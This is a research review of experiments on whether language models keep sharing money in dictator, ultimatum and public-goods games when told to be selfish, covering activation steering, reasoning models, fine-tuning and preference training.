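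Steering the model towards generosity also raised the minimum offer it would accept in the ultimatum game. A preference for equal splits would have this effect, because it makes a player give more as a dictator and demand more as a responder. A general pull towards the middle of the range would too. Concern for the proposer's payoff would not, since it gives a responder less reason to reject an offer. The steering direction therefore seems to capture something closer to a preference for equal splits than to altruism.

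Zhang and colleagues ran placebo tests to check whether steering just changes numbers. They applied the direction to three short arithmetic puzzles, including one about the price of a ball when a bat and ball together cost $12 and the bat costs $10 more. The answers hardly changed, which rules out a crude effect on every number the model produces. But each puzzle has one correct answer, and a mild bias towards 50 might not be enough to change the model's answer.

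A more demanding comparison would use a choice with no correct answer and no other person. Zhang and colleagues ran two such tasks. In one, the model divided $100 between a safe and a risky asset, and in the other, between today and next year. They plot the results as curves but don't state averages. A large shift in these tasks would suggest that the direction affects how the model divides money in general.

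### Recalled results or a tendency to share

One explanation for why models still share when told to be selfish is that the wording of the game leads them to answer as participants did in published experiments. Another is that training has given them a general tendency to share, which is sometimes stronger than the selfish instruction.

The models' own explanations support the idea that they were recalling a familiar game. Phi 4 defended an offer of 40 percent by citing game theory, where offers of 40 to 50 percent are "commonly accepted". That argument applies to the ultimatum game, but in Cook and colleagues' game Player A keeps everything if the offer is refused, and so has no reason to want it accepted. An explanation may not reveal how a model reached its answer, but this mistake is hard to explain unless the model had confused the two games. The size of the offers is also consistent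 with recall, since most of these models came closer to the human average for the ultimatum game than to the human average for the dictator game.

Gemma 3 made the same mistake but reached the opposite answer. It offered almost nothing, on the assumption that the other player would prefer a little to nothing, which is the textbook solution to the ultimatum game. The literature contains both this self-interest prediction and the human results that contradict it, so recall can make a model look selfish or generous. A selfish instruction may work partly by making the textbook solution more relevant to recall.

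A better test of recall changes the payoffs so that the familiar answer earns less. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave ultimatum responders 40 points for rejecting an offer, so a payoff maximiser should reject any offer below 40 out of 100. Twelve open models each faced a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 points.

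Only the model trained to reason at length put its threshold at 40. Two others moved their thresholds part of the way, two moved them in the wrong direction and three had no threshold at all. One model showed a threshold only when the payoffs changed, and it was at the usual human level. Recall would produce that result, but the other failures look more like an inability to use the new payoffs. The prompts didn't tell the models to be selfish, so the experiment shows how well they follow incentives, not how much they resist an instruction.

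The steering results are better evidence for a general tendency. Zhang and colleagues' direction came from the dictator game and changed behaviour in several others. Those games are all famous experiments, however, so the model's memory of how participants behave could also explain why the effect carried over. Cook and colleagues' direction is harder to explain that way, because it came from prompts about a currency trade and still changed how much the model gave in the dictator game. But a direction that can produce sharing isn't necessarily responsible for the sharing that remains under a selfish instruction.

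The evidence fits a learned preference for equal splits that some descriptions of the game bring out much more than others. If the models had a broad concern for other people, they should have given a best friend a larger discount than an acquaintance, but they didn't. If they were simply recalling the dictator game, they should have given smaller amounts and more often given nothing. An equal split is a familiar answer when the task is for two parties to divide a sum, but much less so when it is for a trader to set a price.

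No one has yet combined a disguised game with a selfish instruction in a way that would settle whether models keep sharing because they recall the game or because they have a general tendency to share. The disguise would have to preserve the unfairness, so that keeping the money still left someone with nothing. Models should follow the instruction more closely in the disguised game if recall interferes with it, but the disguise should make little difference if a general tendency to share outweighs the instruction.

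### What small open models reveal about large ones

Swapping features or adding directions requires access to a model's internal activations. Cook and colleagues left out GPT-4 and Claude because those models' weights are closed. The detailed evidence about internal causes therefore comes mostly from models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and the feature swaps come from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

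A small model like Llama 3.1 8B can show that a mechanism is possible. In that model, a small set of features changes how much it gives, and the word "selfish" only partly shifts them. Larger models may contain similar features, since they learn from similar text. But even if they do, that wouldn't determine how strongly a larger model responds to an instruction to be selfish, or how much it would still give.

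Scout and Maverick both belong to the Llama 4 family, but as Player A one gave 45 percent and the other 2 percent. The larger models in Horton and colleagues' experiment showed almost no generosity when told to be selfish, so there was little for such features to explain. Steering experiments on large open models could show whether the selfish instruction moves the same features further or whether those models reach a selfish answer in some other way.

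## Reasoning and training: what makes models more or less willing to play selfishly

Reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, usually give less than models that answer at once, even when no one tells them to be selfish. Most experiments with reasoning models measure this default behaviour, so they are only indirect evidence of how much the models still share when told to be selfish. Further training can also make a model more selfish, but the evidence that training made models generous in the first place is mostly circumstantial.

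### The same games with and without reasoning

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested five pairs of models on six games, 100 times each. Only one model in each pair reasons at length. The prompts set no goal. In the dictator game, the model divided 100 points. The public-goods game had groups of four and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5, and the model contributed either all or none of its 100 points. In the ultimatum game, the model stated the lowest offer it would accept.

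| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Average gift as dictator | Contributed to the pool | Minimum acceptable offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 49.6% → 42.0% | 96% → 20% | 10.0% → 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47.3% → 29.7% | 100% → 2% | 9.2% → 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 48.8% → 27.6% | 23% → 0% | 10.0% → 21.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41.0% → 32.1% | 99% → 93% | 20.1% → 22.1% |
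| Qwen3 30B, thinking off → on | 50.0% → 9.9% | 64% → 0% | 27.5% → 21.2% |

Gifts and contributions fell in every pair, but by very different amounts. In the dictator game, four of the five reasoning models still gave about as much as humans or more. In the public-goods game, four of the five contributed in no more than a fifth of the trials.

The average gift from the reasoning model o1 again seems to combine zeros with equal splits. The model gave nothing in 16 percent of its answers. If it split the points equally in all the others, its average would be 42.0 percent with a standard deviation of 18.3 points, exactly as reported. Reasoning therefore led o1 to keep everything about one time in six, rather than making it slightly less generous every time. DeepSeek R1's answers stayed close to its average of 27.6 percent, with a standard deviation of only 4 points. Its average is almost the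 same as the human one, which could be a coincidence or a figure the model had learned from the literature.

R1's behaviour in the two games is hard to reconcile with a general concern for others. A dictator gives up one point for every point the other player receives. In this public-goods game, a player who contributes loses 50 points, and the other three gain 150 between them. A player who cares enough about others to give away 28 points as dictator should be even more willing to contribute, yet R1 never did. It may have predicted that the others would keep their points. Contributing would then have left it with fewer points than they had, which a player who dislikes inequality would avoid. R1 might also have contributed 20 or 30 points if the choice had not been all or nothing.

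Reasoning had no consistent effect on the minimum share that ultimatum responders would accept. It lowered the minimum in three of the five pairs, though only Qwen3's drop was clearly significant, and raised it in the other two. With thinking switched on, Claude's minimum was 22 percent, the same as the Santa Clara students' before their lesson in self-interest.

The Claude and Qwen3 pairs are the fairest comparisons because each is a single model that can answer with or without extended thinking, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in other ways. Thinking eliminated Qwen3's contributions but barely changed Claude's. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) also found little effect in newer models. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 percent of the time with thinking and 39.8 percent without it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 26.5 percent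 of the time with thinking and 28.5 percent without it. But the versions without thinking could still write a few sentences before choosing, which may have given them some of the effect of reasoning.

### Making GPT-4o think again

Li and Shirado also compared GPT-4o's answers with and without reasoning, which holds the model constant. When it answered the public-goods question immediately, it contributed in 96 percent of trials. When they required five or six reasoning steps, the rate fell by about 60 percent, and with 15 steps it was 33 percent. Showing the model its first answer and letting it revise lowered the rate by 57.7 percent.

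The fall from 96 to 33 percent is too large to be explained by more random answers alone, which would also look like growing selfishness but would lower the rate only to about 50 percent. A better explanation lies in the reasoning steps. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o set out the consequences of each option and ended by "maximizing self-interest", in effect giving itself a selfish instruction that was not in the prompt.

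The prompts also said that future interaction was uncertain, so some of the contributions may have been investments in later rounds. When the game ran for ten rounds, groups of four o1 models contributed about 20 percent of the time throughout. With GPT-4o in the group, o1 contributed somewhat more and GPT-4o contributed less than it did among its own copies. Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning models don't defect unconditionally, since their choices depend on how the others play and on how much they have to contribute.

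### Free-riding where players can punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, and in each round every player chose between two groups. Members of only one group could reward or punish each other. Each player had 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the experimenters multiplied each group's pool by 1.6. Members of the sanctioning group received 20 more tokens and could use each one to give another member one token or take three away. The experimenters deliberately left any goal out of the prompts.

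| Model | Average contribution out of 20 | Choices of 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in the experiment the game is based on contributed 18.3 tokens. Every ordinary model contributed more than every reasoning model. But if reasoning alone lowered contributions, o3-mini should have contributed less at higher reasoning effort. Its average contribution instead rose across the three effort settings, although the figure for high effort comes from a single run.

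Contributions in this game are poor evidence of generosity. A selfish player may contribute to earn rewards or avoid punishment. The return also depends on how many players choose the same group. When all seven are in one group, a player gets back 0.23 for each token contributed. A player alone in a group gets back 1.6 per token, so even a selfish player should contribute everything.

The models' stated reasons suggest that reasoning reduces contributions partly by correcting errors. Llama 3.3 justified contributing all 20 tokens as maximising the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". That is wrong for a single round, though its explanation also cited the possibility of influencing the other players. In a round without sanctions, the reasoning model o1-mini also appealed to its own payoff, but correctly explained that contributing nothing would earn it the most.

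Neither study was designed to test selfish instructions, but they show that default giving can disappear when a model reasons, even when no one tells it to be selfish. The fraction of default giving that survives a selfish instruction therefore means little for a model like Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which hardly contributed by default.

Zhang and colleagues found that most of the features behind Llama's generous answers are also active on multi-step reasoning problems. This need not conflict with the results, because the same features also carried the effect of the selfish prompt, and Llama answered with a bare number, without any written reasoning. The features may help a model turn whatever the prompt asks for into a choice. If so, better reasoning should make a model follow a selfish instruction more closely rather than make it kinder.

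### Reasoning models told to maximise their points

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) come closer to testing this in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. In their basic prompt, they told players to decide "based on what you think will maximize your points". A February 2026 revision reports results for GPT-4o and two small reasoning models from 2025, o3-mini and o4-mini. Each model played three games with six sets of payoffs, 50 times for each set.

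The three games were a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first player's move, a trust game and an ultimatum game. The second player's choices are the most informative, because this player doesn't have to guess what anyone else will do. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, a second player whose partner has cooperated can take 90 points and leave 10, or cooperate so that both get 45, which makes the choice a dictator game with two options. In the trust game, the second player either shares the proceeds of the first player's investment or keeps most of them. In the ultimatum game, rejecting an unequal offer leaves both players with 10 points, which is always less than the second player was offered.

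| Second player | Returned cooperation | Shared the investment | Accepted the unequal offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest prediction | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| People (112 participants) | 31% | 33% | 91% |
| o3-mini, basic prompt | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini, basic prompt | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 98% | 95% | 92% |
| GPT-4o, told to be "purely self-interested" | 100% | 97% | 95% |
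| GPT-4o, fine-tuned to be self-interested | 0% | 55% | 56% |

The two reasoning models played almost exactly as self-interest predicts. GPT-4o almost always cooperated in the first two games, and the stronger selfish instruction didn't reduce its cooperation. Taken at face value, GPT-4o was still very generous, cooperating at more than three times the rate at which humans returned cooperation. This result also contradicts Horton and colleagues' experiment, in which GPT-4o almost always took the larger payoff when told to care only about its own.

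The prompt's layout may explain much of the discrepancy. Lu and colleagues asked for coded answers of no more than 20 characters, in which 1 stood for cooperating or accepting and 0 for the alternative. They gave two sample answers for each game. In every sample, the second player chose 1, except in reply to a defection, where one sample had 0 and the other 1.

GPT-4o's average answers closely resemble these samples. In the prisoner's dilemma, one sample was 1, 1, 0 (cooperate first, return cooperation, punish defection) and the other was 0, 1, 1. With the basic prompt, the model averaged 0.97, 0.98 and 0.02, close to the first sample. With the self-interested prompt, it averaged 0.66, 1.00 and 0.34, about what it would get by giving the first sample two thirds of the time and the second one third. The match is looser when each set of payoffs is considered separately, so GPT-4o may not simply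 have copied the samples. But the selfish instruction made it more likely to cooperate with a partner who had just defected, which is neither selfish nor fair.

As a proposer, GPT-4o offered an equal split 85 percent of the time under the self-interested prompt, but that doesn't settle the matter either. It predicted that responders would reject many unequal offers, and given those predictions, an equal split was often the more profitable choice.

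The reasoning models were given the same samples and still chose according to the payoffs. Reasoning may therefore help a model follow a selfish goal by keeping it from defaulting to a ready-made answer. Newer models seem to need this help less. The six models in Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 experiment contributed nothing under a selfish goal, whether or not they reasoned at length.

### Training a model to be selfish

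Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on chosen examples. They made a self-interested version and a moral version, using 400 examples for each. Every example was a prisoner's dilemma with its own payoffs, followed by a worked calculation and the best choice for that type of player. No person supplied or rated the answers.

The self-interested player maximises its own expected payoff. The moral player follows a rule inspired by Kant and maximises

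½ × (own expected payoff) + ½ × (own payoff if the other player used the same strategy).

The calculations assumed that others cooperate as often as people did in an earlier experiment: 33 percent of the time when moving first, 28 percent in reply to cooperation and 11 percent in reply to defection. In one example, players get 81 each if both cooperate and 38 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 90 and a lone cooperator 34. The expected payoff for the first player is 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16 from cooperating and 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72 from defecting. So even a self-interested player should cooperate when moving first, but it should always defect when moving second. For four fifths of the examples, Lu and colleagues picked payoffs for which the right answer differed from what other types, such as an altruist, would choose.

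In the game it was trained on, the self-interested version never cooperated as second player, which matched its target exactly. Prompting had produced nothing similar. As first player, it cooperated every time, even though defecting would have earned more given its own predictions of how others would play. Lu and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of the training data, which included many cases where cooperating first was the best choice.

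The training carried over only partly to the other games. In the trust game, the self-interested version still shared the investment 55 percent of the time, down from 95 percent. In a variant without cues about the player's identity, it shared only 9 percent of the time, so the wording still mattered after fine-tuning.

In the ultimatum game, the training moved responders away from the target. The fine-tuned model accepted at least 96 percent of offers of 30 points or more but no offers of 15, although rejecting left it with 10 points. Overall, it accepted 56 percent of offers, compared with 95 percent for GPT-4o with the self-interested prompt. The moral version accepted 49 percent of unequal offers, although its formula also scores accepting higher.

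Lu and colleagues estimated each version's preferences from its choices. The weight on aversion to being ahead, called *b* earlier, fell from 0.61 in ordinary GPT-4o to 0.22 in the self-interested version. The target was zero. The estimate for people is 0.24, so by this measure the version trained for pure self-interest was about as averse to being ahead as an average person. The moral version's weight on the Kantian part of its formula was 0.41, fairly close to the target of 0.5.

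Chen, Hansen and Lu say in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that prompts change average behaviour modestly, while fine-tuning produces distinct types whose choices fit their beliefs. The types are distinct, but the self-interested version's opening moves didn't fit its beliefs, and as a responder it acted further from self-interest than the model did before fine-tuning.

### Did preference training make models generous?

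Many researchers suspect that models give money away because of the training that makes them pleasant to talk to. In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences, and developers use its scores to adjust the language model. If raters prefer fair and agreeable answers to greedy ones, the model could learn to split money equally even when told to be selfish. Safety training might also make it less likely to take advantage of others.

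The argument is plausible, but the raw text that models first learn from could have the same effect, because it contains many equal splits and reports of experiments in which people share. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare models that differ in little besides their preference training.

Yadav and colleagues had another model reword the prompts for GPT-4o's greedy proposers and found similar results. They concluded that the behaviour comes from preference training rather than from the phrasing. Their check makes an accident of phrasing less likely, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible, because a habit learned from raw text would survive rewording just as well.

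Comparing successive models is more informative, and it does not support a simple version of the claim. According to *Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), GPT-3.5 rejected ultimatum offers more often than people do, while GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected them less often. All three had been through preference training, as had the models in Affonso's comparison of 25 models in 38 games. In that comparison, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and similar games rose from 8 percent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57 percent in Gemini 3 Flash, but fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 6 percent in GPT-5 Mini.

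These two families moved in opposite directions, which suggests that preference training doesn't always make models generous. The content of the training could still matter, and Affonso thinks it does because models from the same developer often behave alike. The four larger Claude models, for example, each cooperated 69 to 72 percent of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training on a written set of principles may teach models to value cooperation, but acknowledges that the data aren't enough to identify the cause.

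Another weakness of the comparison is that the larger Claude models played only against scripted strategies, while the smaller ones also played against other models. Opponents can strongly affect how a model plays. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, cooperated 93 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 5 percent after a defection. Part of the gap between large and small Claude models may therefore come from the difference in opponents.

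Affonso's final rounds come closer to measuring generosity, because cooperation there can't bring a return. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine, then never in round ten. These are default rates, because Affonso planned to test prompts with different goals but didn't run them at scale, and high rates may not hold under a selfish instruction. The later Claude Opus 4.8 opened with offers near the minimum when Yadav and colleagues gave it a greedy persona.

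Phelps and Russell gave selfish roles to three successive releases of GPT-3.5, but all three had already been instruction-tuned, so comparing them can't show what effect that tuning had.

The reasoning models are also a problem for the claim. OpenAI trained o3-mini to be a helpful and safe assistant too, but it still played almost exactly as self-interest predicts. Either preference training isn't enough to produce generosity, or the later training on mathematics and programming problems overrides it. The fine-tuning experiment shows how easily that could happen, since 400 examples were enough to stop GPT-4o from returning cooperation. It doesn't show that training made the model share in the first place.

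A direct test of training's effect would have one model play after each stage, from training on raw text to instruction tuning to preference training, under both a neutral prompt and a selfish instruction. None of these experiments did this. Cheung and colleagues, whom Affonso cites, made a similar comparison for moral dilemmas and found that preference training strengthened some biases, including a bias towards doing nothing.

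In the money games, the model trained only on raw text might keep giving when told to be selfish only because, like the early GPT-3 models, it can't follow the instruction. Experimenters would therefore also need to check whether it takes the larger payoff when no one else is affected. If preference training causes the continued giving, models should give more by default after that stage than just before it, and a selfish instruction should cut their default giving by a smaller fraction.
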